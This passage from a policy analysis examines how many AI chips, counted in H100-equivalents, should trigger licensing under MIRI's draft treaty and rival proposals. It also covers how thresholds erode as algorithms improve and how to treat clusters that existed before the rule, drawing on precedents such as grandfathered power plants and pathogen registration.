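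The B200 matters most for ordinary buyers. Nvidia (2025) lists the eight-chip DGX B200 server at 36 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic without sparsity. Multiplying 36,000 trillion operations per second by 8 bits gives 288,000 TPP, above the limit of 253,184, and one server on its own exceeds both limits. Nvidia's page for the bare eight-chip board lists 72 petaFLOPS without sparsity, which would double the count to 36 H100-equivalents. That label is probably a mistake, because the page gives the same figure for 4-bit arithmetic, where a chip normally runs twice as fast. The server is covered either way, but a regulator would do better to certify each chip's TPP than to rely on makers' web pages.

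Newer servers undercut Rahman's claim that the memory test would impose only a minimal burden. He lists research workstations and "DGX-class servers (640 GB)" among the machines well below the limit, but 640 GB is the memory of the H100 generation. Nvidia's eight-chip boards after the H200 have 1,440 GB, then 2,100 GB, and the Rubin version has 2,300 GB. AMD's newer chips also exceed the limit on computing speed. Eight MI355X chips, at about 2.5 petaFLOPS each by AMD's figures, equal 20 H100s. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register, which does not match the 1,280 GB he recommends.

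So a company with one eight-chip server falls outside the rule if the chips are H100s but under it if they are the next generation. Drafters can't fix this just by raising the memory limit as servers grow, because the limit exists to prevent small sites from having a lot of memory. They could exempt single servers, but the exemption would allow more memory with each new generation of chips.

### Cases the definition handles badly

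If two firms each keep 12 H100s in rented locked cages in the same datacenter, on separate networks, their chips are co-located under MIRI's definition and so form one cluster of 24. This does little harm in a large datacenter, because the site would need a declaration anyway. The definition causes more trouble in an office tower, where three tenants on different floors with one H100 server each match the draft's example of a covered cluster, even though they may not know about each other.

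Article V puts the duty on the state, so national law would have to decide whether the landlord or the tenants must report. Drafters could count co-located chips as one holding only if they share an owner, room or network. A firm might then hide a larger cluster by dividing it among shell companies in the same building, so the rule would need a check on who actually controls the chips.

A firm with an eight-chip H100 server at each of ten branches owns 80 H100s, but it has ten exempt holdings as long as the links between branches are slow and each server works alone. But MIRI's phrase is "perform workloads together", and a workload need not be training. If the firm's software sends customers' questions to whichever branch has a free server, the ten servers arguably perform a workload together, which would make them a covered cluster of 80 chips with no single building to declare.

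A firm's past arrangement of its chips also matters. Article V forbids breaking up a covered cluster to get under the limit, so a firm that had all 80 chips in one room when the agreement began could not spread them over its branches, while a rival that had always kept its 80 chips apart could continue to do so. Inspectors would have to know where chips used to be as well as where they are now.

Chips in boxes also count. Chips can be co-located without being powered on or networked, and Article V treats surplus chips as working ones, so 17 H100s on a reseller's shelf are a covered cluster. This is reasonable in a rule against the quick assembly of clusters, and it saves inspectors from having to test every chip. But it is awkward for an owner right at the limit. Two H100 servers hold exactly 16 chips and are exempt because the definition covers only holdings of more than 16, but storing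 one spare chip with them would make the whole holding a covered cluster.

Owners have good reason to keep spares. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, which Rahman calculates is one failure per 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, two servers would have about three failures in a year of continuous use. Not every failure is a dead chip, but a dead chip still counts towards the limit, and the owner may not sell its parts without permission. Allowing one or two spares per server would solve most of this problem.

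Some hardware combines AI and general computing so closely that nobody could count them separately. In AMD's MI300A, ordinary processor cores and AI circuits share one package and one pool of memory. Most of these chips have gone into supercomputers such as El Capitan, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI300X Architecture at Hot Chips 2024* (2024). Scher and colleagues' draft agreement covers mixed machines whatever their purpose, provided the chips could train or run AI and are over the limit. Its examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer", so even a machine used only to forecast the weather would need inspectors.

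The draft also asks states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers in declared facilities, so that monitors can more easily tell what the AI chips are doing. Scher and colleagues concede that datacenters often mix the two already and that separating them may not be worth the trouble. Separation is impossible in a supercomputer built from MI300As.

Memory raises the same difficulty. The NVL72 rack has 13.4 TB of memory on its AI chips and another 17 TB on its ordinary processors, with a fast link between the two kinds of chip. The definition counts only the memory on AI chips, so it excludes the 17 TB. On an MI300A, both kinds of processor share one pool of memory, so a regulator would have to count all of it or choose an arbitrary share.

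## How large should a holding be before it needs a licence?

The published proposals would start regulating clusters at sizes from 16 H100-equivalents to about 1,000. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how large a training run must be to be dangerous. Drafters who worry only about the very largest runs can leave most owners alone, but those who think a fairly small run could be dangerous have to track small clusters.

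### The proposed lines

Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give any numbers. One, the "pause button" from Al Ramiah's group, caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no limit on clusters. The other three give the thresholds below. Dividing each speed by 989 trillion operations per second, an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, gives the equivalent number of H100s.

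| Proposal | Trigger | H100-equivalents | What the trigger starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | More than 16 H100s in speed or memory | 16 | Declared facility, monitoring and inspection |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | A licence for the cluster |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,011 | Reports to a regulator, and regular permission from a remote supervisor |
| *A Narrow Path*, ceiling | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,111 | A ban on the cluster |
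| Aguirre, ceiling | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,112 | A ban on running any AI system that fast |

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison gives no number format for the last four thresholds. If a regulator counted 8-bit operations, half as many H100s would reach each of them.

MIRI's draft has no lighter tier in which an owner only has to register. An owner of 17 H100s has the same basic duties as an owner of 17,000, although the smaller owner is more likely to have to move the chips.

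*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti's group, would require a licence for any cluster above one threshold of computing power and ban any cluster above a higher one. A single GB200 NVL72 rack, at 180 petaFLOPS, exceeds the licensing threshold, and 56 racks exceed the higher one. The cluster of 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained a model also exceeds the higher threshold, so the proposal would outlaw clusters that companies already run.

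In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks governments to make companies report the computation behind any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In the *Appendixes*, he adds a stricter rule for hardware. Chips in a fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The governor, by default the company that sold the chips, would also receive data on their activity. Koopmanschap and Barten reasonably class this as licensing, but the permission applies to the hardware, and nobody would have to move the chips to a particular building.

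Aguirre sets his threshold at roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, but these amounts aren't equivalent. 100 B200s equal about 230 H100s by the TPP count in MIRI's draft, so an owner who relied on the B200 figure would start reporting at less than a quarter of the computing power set by the H100 figure. Aguirre probably used a B200 speed that assumes sparsity and an H100 speed that does not.

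Aguirre's 10²⁰ figure limits the rate at which an AI system computes while producing its outputs. It is easy to mistake for a limit on the size of a datacenter, partly because Koopmanschap and Barten list it beside the ceiling from *A Narrow Path*. A company with 200,000 H100s could comply by running many separate systems, each slower than the limit.

### How long an unlicensed cluster would need

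An H100 working at half capacity in 8-bit arithmetic performs about 990 trillion operations per second, almost exactly its full 16-bit rating, because the chip is twice as fast in 8-bit. A cluster rated at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and run this way therefore needs 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives the same calculation for the largest cluster that would stay under each threshold, and for a 64-chip threshold that one critic of MIRI has suggested.

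| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (MIRI) | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 64 H100s (MIRI's critic) | 1.8 days | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (*A Narrow Path*) | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Aguirre) | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (*A Narrow Path*, ceiling) | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

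Scher and colleagues call running chips at half their capacity in 8-bit arithmetic realistic but optimistic, so a real run would probably take longer than the table shows. The table also does not account for breakdowns, which matter over two years.

The two years in the first row are the core of MIRI's case for 16, but they apply only to new models. The draft sets a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which means further training of a finished model, and it counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of these. An owner with 16 H100s could train one past the cap in 73 days with no inspector present. It would take 146 days with eight H100s, the lower threshold that Scher and colleagues say regulators might need one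 day.

Each licensing threshold also needs to be judged against the training cap in the same proposal. MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, while Aguirre and *A Narrow Path* would ban those above 10²⁷. The largest unlicensed cluster would take 317 years to reach the cap under *A Narrow Path*, 32 years under Aguirre's proposal and two years under MIRI's draft. By this measure MIRI's threshold is the loosest of the three, even though it covers by far the most owners. If MIRI had adopted a 10²⁷ cap and kept its two-year margin, its threshold would be about 16,000 H100s.

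### Would 64 H100s be low enough?

In an online exchange about the draft, one critic estimated that the largest training runs to date used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity in 16-bit arithmetic would need 1,981 years to match that, far longer than the ban is likely to last. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the critic thought it would be enough if an unlicensed owner needed about 50 years to complete one. Allowing for algorithms becoming ten times as efficient, the critic arrived at a limit of 64 H100s.

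MIRI replied that most of the disagreement came from the two sides having different targets, because its draft bans training runs from 10²⁴ FLOP and the critic was trying to prevent runs 500 times larger. It also recommended counting in 8-bit arithmetic, which developers increasingly use for training. That change alone lowers the critic's answer to 32.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the lower target. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself, and developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It thought that the best models then were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but might be close.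 So it chose a cap a little below the computation used to train two strong open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. A training run at the cap would cost around a million dollars.

MIRI admits its own number is a gamble too, since 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough. It says it isn't committed to these thresholds and that negotiators should study them further.

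The critic's allowance for better algorithms is the weakest part of the argument. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, so the 50-year margin would shrink quickly unless the agreement also stopped research. But the critic is right that a threshold of 16 is far stricter than needed to prevent another run on the scale of today's largest, so it makes sense only to someone who accepts a cap near 10²⁴.

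### How many sites each line would reach

Power draw gives a rough idea of how many sites each threshold would cover, because an H100 with its share of the server uses about a kilowatt. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 report by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which puts the number of datacenters worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

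| Line | Approximate power | Datacenters of that size or larger |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | About 3,400, by interpolation |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 H100s | 0.016 MW | No estimate, but more than at 0.1 MW |

The figure for 1 megawatt is estimated from the middle of each range, assuming that the number of sites falls at a steady rate in between, about fivefold for every tenfold rise in size.

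These figures are poor guides to the number of AI clusters. They include datacenters with few or no AI chips, which inflates the count. Pilz and Heim also warn that they probably missed many facilities in China and many that companies run for themselves, which lowers it. Newer chips also do more work per kilowatt than the H100, so a datacenter now needs less power to reach each threshold.

The pattern matters more than the exact numbers. Sites a tenth of the size are only about five times as common, so lowering the threshold adds many sites but relatively little power. If the same curve holds for the largest sites, those above 1 megawatt make up about a fifth of all sites above 0.1 megawatt and use roughly 85 to 90 percent of the power. Lowering the threshold from 1 megawatt to 0.1 would add roughly 14,000 sites, which use the remaining 10 to 15 percent.

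AI chips are probably even more concentrated than datacenters in general. Large training runs need fast links between chips, so owners have good reason to put thousands in one place, and few can afford that many. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A single site with 100,000 H100s holds as many chips as 6,250 clusters at MIRI's limit.

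The other 4.5 million chips limit how many small owners there can be. If all these chips sat in clusters just big enough to cross a line, there would be about 4,400 clusters at Aguirre's line, 44,000 at the one in *A Narrow Path* and 260,000 at MIRI's. The real numbers must be much lower, because many of the chips sit in larger clusters and some sit in clusters below every line. Still, a regulator using MIRI's line should plan for tens of thousands of licensees, while one using Aguirre's might have a few thousand.

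### What a low line buys

A government that only wanted to supervise most of the world's AI computing power would set the threshold near 1,000 H100s, which would save it a lot of work. Aguirre counts this as an advantage of his plan, which would place requirements on a few major companies and govern only fairly large clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that as the threshold falls, more people have enough chips to break the agreement, and inspectors have more sites to supervise.

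Scher and colleagues want a low threshold because even a small share of 20 million chips is a lot to leave unmonitored. A low threshold also makes it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many unlicensed sites. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 1,300 H100s. If each site were filled to the limit, the developer would need two unlicensed sites under Aguirre's threshold, 13 under *A Narrow Path*'s and 82 under MIRI's draft. These figures ignore the efficiency lost to slow links between sites, which would make the run harder under every threshold and hardest under MIRI's.

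A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private individuals fall below the threshold. Scher and colleagues also wanted a threshold that nobody would cross by accident with a few old games consoles. The holders above it are mostly universities, start-ups and firms that bought a few servers, and many of them use the chips to run existing models.

The biggest problem with MIRI's threshold is that inspectors may not be able to enforce it. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "unfortunately probably isn't reliably monitorable", and says that it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its thresholds. It notes that a run on 16 chips would have to go unnoticed for two years. That is some reassurance about new models, but much less about post-training, which needs only ten weeks.

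A licensing threshold can be useful even if it can't be enforced. Law-abiding owners will declare their clusters, and the others will be breaking the law from the first day, which gives the police something to investigate and employees something to report. But some honest owners will pay to comply while dishonest ones go unpunished, and a lower threshold increases the number of both.

### Why a fixed line goes out of date

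Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed falls threefold each year, based on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI also thought that recent data pointed to a much faster trend than threefold.

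To keep unlicensed owners from reaching a given level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same rate. The table shows what each threshold would have to be, in H100-equivalents.

| Line at the start | Threefold, after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Sixfold, after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
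| 101 | 34 | 11 | 3.7 | 17 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,011 | 337 | 112 | 37 | 169 | 28 | 4.7 |

MIRI's threshold would fall below a single H100 in about two and a half years on the slower estimate and about a year and a half on the faster one. The fastest gaming cards have about a third of an H100's computing speed, so the rule would cover them within about another year. It would cover ordinary PCs, which are far weaker, some years after that. Scher and colleagues expect that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

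Starting with a higher threshold gains only a few years. Aguirre's threshold of 1,011 H100s would have to fall to MIRI's 16 in less than four years on the threefold trend, or a little over two on the sixfold trend. Both periods are short compared with the decades for which MIRI wants the ban to last.

Delay in reaching an agreement also uses up the margin. MIRI expected the agreement to take effect one to two years after it published its thresholds. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 on the slower trend and 3.6 × 10²⁵ on the faster one. Both figures are well above the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, which the cap was meant to stay below.

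These calculations assume that research continues at its usual pace. If the draft's restrictions on research worked, the line could stay roughly where it was, but they would have to work almost perfectly because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. After another jump of that size, the line would immediately have to drop from 16 H100s to about two, and the regulator would have seen no gradual trend beforehand.

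Cheaper hardware causes a different problem, because a fixed threshold would cover many more owners over time. Keep the Future Human cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30 percent a year. If this continued, the performance of 16 H100s, which cost $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $170,000 by 2028. Most of the newly covered owners would only have bought an ordinary new server. Aguirre expects his own cap to catch smaller and smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually individual chips.

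Better algorithms are a reason to lower the licensing threshold, while cheaper chips mean that even the existing threshold covers more people each year. Raising it would relieve those owners, but it would weaken the rule when better algorithms call for a stricter one.

### Who could move the line

Under Article III of MIRI's draft treaty, the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, proposes changes to the size at which a cluster is covered. Its Director-General can change this threshold immediately when waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto.

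The emergency power would let the agency respond to a breakthrough within a day, which no ordinary treaty amendment could do. But 30 days gives owners very little time. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for gathering clusters apply only when the agreement begins, and the draft sets no separate deadline for owners whom a lower threshold later brings under the rule. An emergency cut from 16 H100s to eight could expire before most of the affected owners had moved any chips.

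The veto causes more trouble in the long run. If Washington and Beijing disagree about whether to lower the line, it doesn't move, and each year of disagreement lets unlicensed owners train better models. A member that benefits from a loose rule can block a reduction just by refusing to agree. The rule could instead include an automatic reduction, such as halving the line every year unless the council votes to keep it. A member that wanted the looser rule would then have to persuade the other. The council would need reliable figures on algorithmic progress for this to work, and the two published estimates differ by a factor of two each year.

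Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study, and suggest that such details might go in separate documents outside the main treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works this way, with the details of inspections in agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A number in a separate document would be easier to change than one in a treaty that every member state had to ratify again.

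In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre also describes an international agency that could lower the computation limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if developers reached something like provable guarantees of safety. The agency would agree the limits with the member states, and the limits would then have legal force in each country.

### The case for tiers

A regulator could start with a high threshold and lower it in stages. Scher and colleagues consider a plan in which states would declare and centralise every datacenter above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then every one above 10,000 in the next 30 days, then progressively smaller ones. This would bring most of the computing power under supervision first and give intelligence agencies time to build up their search for smaller clusters. But a state would also have longer to hide chips while its larger sites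 went through the process. Scher and colleagues compare the idea to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

Tiers could also be permanent, with heavier duties for larger clusters, based on how quickly each could finish a forbidden training run. A cluster of about 100 H100s needs 116 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a surprise visit every two or three months could catch the run before it finished, as long as inspectors could trust the machine's records. At 1,000 H100s the same run takes 12 days, so visits would have to be weekly. At 10,000 it takes 28 hours, so only continuous monitoring would work. MIRI's draft would monitor all three sizes in much the same way, and the smallest would cost the most per chip to supervise.

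The cap on post-training weakens this scheme, because at 10²³ FLOP the time between visits is ten times shorter. Even a cluster of 100 H100s would need a visit about once a week. A regulator could use light supervision for small clusters only if it accepted some risk that their owners would modify existing models, or had another way to check for that.

A registration tier below the licensing line would also tell the authority who owns smaller sets of chips. It will need to know this if the line has to fall from 16 H100s to eight and then to two, and by then it will be late to start looking. Scher and colleagues considered making owners register every chip of this class and decided against it, because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the large clusters. In their draft they ask only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent.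 That is sensible if the line stays at 16, but if it has to fall, those sales records will be the authority's only list of who owns the smaller sets.

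## What should happen to clusters already running when the rule takes effect?

When a licensed-datacenter rule takes effect, the company from the earlier example still has 24 H100s in its back room. It bought them legally and uses them every day. A regulator could treat them in six main ways.

| Option | What the company does | Main cost | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Nothing, or files a notice | Almost none | All 24 chips for as long as they run |
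| Exemption until sale or upgrade | Keeps the servers as they are | The owner can't sell or improve them without losing the exemption | All 24 chips until something changes |
| Provisional licence with a deadline | Files its papers and keeps running for a fixed time | Officials to process every file | Whatever the chips do before the first inspection |
| In-place conversion | Installs cameras, seals and network limits, and admits inspectors | Equipment and staff for every site, however small | Little, but inspectors have many more places to watch |
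| Relocation | Ships the servers to a licensed datacenter and logs in remotely | Transport, downtime and hosting fees | Chips that go missing on the way |
| Purchase by the state | Sells the servers and rents computing power | Public money | Owners who refuse, unless the sale is compulsory |

In an appendix to MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues combine conversion with relocation. Datacenters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place once they had tamper-evident equipment and enough security to stop anyone carrying chips out. Clusters below 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites. The appendix has no rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, so negotiators would have to decide.

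Size matters because supervision costs much the same at a small site as at a larger one. Two resident inspectors at $150,000 a year each would cost as much in two and a half years as the company paid for its chips. At a site with 10,000 chips, the cost of the same two inspectors would be negligible compared with the price of the chips.

Moving chips to licensed sites would require about a gigawatt of spare power capacity there for every million H100s, since each uses about a kilowatt. Scher and colleagues accept that governments might have to add datacenter space before they could finish gathering chips.

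### Will new chips make the old ones irrelevant?

The case for permanently exempting existing clusters is strongest if old chips soon stop mattering. Manufacturers are adding computing power very quickly, and old chips wear out, so a regulator could control new sales and wait.

Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the world's AI computing power had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Chip lifetimes are less certain. At Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip time, the average chip would last 5.7 years if every failure were permanent, and about 16 percent would be lost each year. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta depreciate their servers over a similar period of five to six years. But that is an estimate of how long a server will be worth keeping, and a chip can run for years after that.

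The table starts with 20 million chips, about the number Epoch AI counted, and treats each as one H100. It applies the 16 percent death rate and shows the surviving chips' share of the total at two growth rates.

| Years after the rule starts | Old chips still working | Total stock at 3.3-fold growth | Old chips' share | Old chips' share if the stock only doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
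| 1 | 16.8 million | 66 million | 25% | 42% |
| 2 | 14.1 million | 218 million | 6% | 18% |
| 3 | 11.8 million | 719 million | 2% | 7% |

The argument is right about shares, because within three years a rule for new chips alone would cover more than nine-tenths of the world's computing power on either assumption. That might be enough for a government that only wants to know where most of that power is.

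MIRI replies that the danger comes from the absolute number of chips left unmonitored, and the same table supports this. Almost 12 million old chips would still be running after three years. If only 1 percent of the original owners' chips were used for forbidden training, about 118,000 of them would survive to the third year. At half capacity, they could perform 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that year, enough for about 3,700 training runs at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

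Better algorithms will also make old chips more useful, unless the draft's restrictions on research are effective. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year while 16 percent of the chips fail, the remaining stock can do about 2.5 times as much useful training each year as the year before.

The growth rate may also fall under the agreement. Scher and colleagues would halt production at any factory whose output inspectors can't track, and a ban on large training runs would remove a major reason to buy chips. Old chips would then remain a large share of the total for much longer than the table suggests.

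### What happened to exempt power plants and machine guns

An exemption also changes how long owners keep the exempt equipment. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict standards for new power plants but exempted existing ones. According to Power Magazine, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumed that owners would have to replace their uncontrolled coal boilers within 15 to 25 years, but utilities maintained them instead.

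*Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) explains why the owner of an exempt plant keeps it open longer than if there were no environmental rule at all. The exemption gives the plant an advantage over any new competitor. The effect is stronger if the owner can modernise the plant without losing the exemption.

In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) studied rules that required new boilers to cut their sulphur dioxide emissions but exempted existing ones. The exemption made an old boiler 60 percent less likely to retire in a given year, lowering the chance from 4 percent to about 1.6 percent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. They estimated the damage from the extra pollution at up to $2.5 billion a year.

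Congress found it hard to end the exemption for old power plants later. *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a Yale Law Journal article, describes a 1998 bill that would have given those plants ten years to meet the standards for new ones, but Congress did not enact it. It would be better to set an end date for exempt clusters in the original chip law, before their owners have organised to defend the exemption.

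An ordinary business has a reason to replace old chips, unlike old boilers, even if they are exempt, because newer chips do much more work per kilowatt. Someone who wants to train a model without inspectors has a reason to keep the old chips, because a new cluster of the same size would have to go into a licensed site.

Machine guns show how slowly an exempted stock can shrink. The federal firearms bureau's rule, *Transfer or possession of machine guns*, lets private people keep and sell only machine guns that were lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986. The article *182,619* in the trade magazine Small Arms Review puts the number of these guns at about 250,000 in 1986 and 182,619 in November 2007. Federal figures published by the blog The Truth About Guns put it at 175,977 in February 2016. The 1986 number is an estimate, so part of the early decline may not be real, but the stock shrank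 by less than half a percent a year in the eight years after 2007.

With no new supply, prices rose. *FOPA 1986 Explained*, on the enthusiasts' site We Like Shooting, reports that a Colt M16 went from $1,800 to more than $30,000. Old chips wear out faster than rifles, but they would also gain scarcity value if their exemption passed to the buyer. The highest bidders might well be people who wanted to avoid inspection.

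A regulator can prevent this by ending the exemption when the owner sells. Owners would then sell less often, but if a regulator has to tolerate unmonitored chips, it is better off when they stay with an owner it knows. The exemption would also need a rule for repairs. If the company could replace each failed chip, its 24-chip cluster might last indefinitely. Without replacements, failures at 16 percent a year would bring the cluster down to the 16-chip limit in a little over two years, provided the authority certified the destruction of each failed chip. A cluster of 1,000 would take more than 20 years to reach the limit.

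### The economics of exempting existing owners

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, is the best-known critic of such exemptions. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that a change in the law is a business risk much like any other, and that insurance and diversified investment usually handle it better than government relief does.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the point with flood damage. If the government pays for the damage, people build too much on flood plains because they don't bear the full loss. Similarly, investors who expect an exemption or a payment will buy too much of whatever the government may later restrict. A company that expected neither would think harder before putting 24 H100s in a back room, and might instead rent space in a datacenter that could easily get a licence.

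Kaplow also ranks the forms of relief, assuming that each is worth the same to the owner. Compensation does the least harm because the dangerous activity stops at once. An exemption is worse because existing owners can continue, and a delay is worse still because newcomers can also start in the meantime. A partial rule that starts immediately is often better than a full rule that starts late, since the last requirements usually add the least benefit. For chips, this favours requiring all owners to declare their clusters and accept a few basic limits on the first day, even if full supervision has to wait.

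His argument applies poorly to past purchases. Hardly anyone who bought an H100 in 2023 expected a 16-chip limit, so few could have bought too many because they expected relief. The argument applies much better to anyone who buys after a government announces the rule. It also assumes the rule is good, so someone who doubts the danger from AI will give more weight to what the owners lose.

A firm promise can also be useful. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues against Kaplow that guaranteed exemptions are efficient for some tax changes. Investors who fear losing a subsidy want a bigger one at the start. If a government paid universities to buy clusters and then made them give the machines up, it might have to offer more money next time.

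Steven Shavell, also at Harvard, is more sympathetic to existing owners. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, starts with a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago. A better and cheaper scrubber then comes on the market. A new factory should obviously install it, but the old factory would pay the full price for only a small improvement, because its old scrubber already removes much of the smoke. In simplified form, the regulator should leave the old equipment alone if

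p₀h ≤ c + p₁h

where h is the harm an accident would do, p₀ is its probability with the old equipment, p₁ is its probability with the new, and c is the cost of changing over. That cost includes removing the old equipment, minus its resale value and the maintenance it would have needed.

Suppose that moving the company's three servers costs $50,000. If the worst plausible misuse would do $1 billion of damage, the move is worth making only if it lowers the probability of that misuse by at least 1 in 20,000. If it would do $10 trillion of damage, a reduction of 1 in 200 million is enough. Whether Shavell's formula favors exempting small clusters therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous people think AI is.

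The formula does show how chips differ from scrubbers. The factory had already reduced its pollution under an earlier rule, but the owner of an office cluster has usually done nothing to prevent forbidden training, so supervision would bring its full benefit. The cost of changing is the only factor in the owner's favour, and it is small for a commercial datacenter that already has guards, cameras and access records.

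Shavell would exempt only things that last, such as equipment and buildings. He sees no reason to exempt behaviour that people can change at once, such as how often they check a tank for leaks. For chips, that means every owner should report its cluster, keep records and admit inspectors from the start. Owners have a case for extra time only if they need to rebuild a room or move the servers.

He also thinks exemptions should usually end, because old equipment gets more expensive to maintain and the benefits of changing tend to rise. Lawmakers often end them when the owner makes a big enough alteration. Many American zoning rules, for example, end an old building's exemption if the owner spends more than about half its value on changes. But owners keep their spending just under the limit, and power companies have fought the EPA in court for years over what counts as routine maintenance rather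 than an alteration. A chip rule can use a simpler test, such as ending the exemption when an owner adds any AI chip or a faster link between servers.

Exemptions are less common where safety is at stake. Shavell notes that an old house may stand closer to the road than a new rule allows, but its owner may still have to connect to the sewer or fence off a hazard. A rule meant to prevent catastrophic AI is also a safety rule, so there is less reason to exempt existing clusters from it.

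### Laboratories that already held dangerous pathogens

American rules on dangerous pathogens at first came close to exempting laboratories that only stored them, but later set a deadline for everyone. Under the 1996 rules, only laboratories that shipped or received the listed agents had to register, according to *Pathogen Security*, a review of the controls. A laboratory that kept cultures and never sent any out could stay off the register.

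After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress extended the duty to possession. The rule in the Federal Register (2002), dated 13 December, required registration, security plans, inspections and a security check on people with access. Laboratories had about eleven months, until 12 November 2003, to complete the process.

The government missed its own deadline. The FBI had to run thousands of checks, and Science (2003) reported in the week before the deadline that no laboratory had received final approval. Officials then let researchers continue if they had submitted the right papers, and a notice in the Federal Register (2003) created provisional registration certificates so that work would not have to stop.

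The Agriculture Department's inspection service, APHIS, set different conditions for newcomers and for laboratories that had the agents on a past date, 11 February 2003. An existing holder could get a provisional certificate if, among other things, the FBI had received everything it needed for its check, including fingerprint cards, by the November deadline.

This is a good model for chips. It made owners responsible for filing but did not punish them for government backlogs. It also let people work with dangerous agents for a time before anyone had vetted them, although most had already been doing that work. A chip regulator would face the same risk with clusters it had registered but not yet visited.

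### MIRI's two timetables

MIRI's draft contains two schedules that don't agree. Article V allows 120 days for clusters of every size, while the appendix on finding chips sets staged deadlines:

- Day 1: states begin monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
- Day 10: monitoring extends to clusters above 1,000.
- Day 100: monitoring extends to clusters above 100, while those below 1,000 move to secure sites.
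- Year 2: states finish finding and gathering the clusters between 16 and 100.

Some of the conflict disappears if declaring a cluster and consolidating it are separate steps. The appendix requires every owner to report on day 1, with all reports expected by day 100, in time for the register Article V requires within 120 days. But Article V also requires states to have consolidated the clusters by then, and on the staged schedule many small ones would not yet have moved.

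One way to test either schedule is to estimate how much computation a cheating owner could finish before monitoring began. The figures below are for chips running at half capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, as MIRI assumes. In the top row, the largest cluster is a site with 100,000 H100s.

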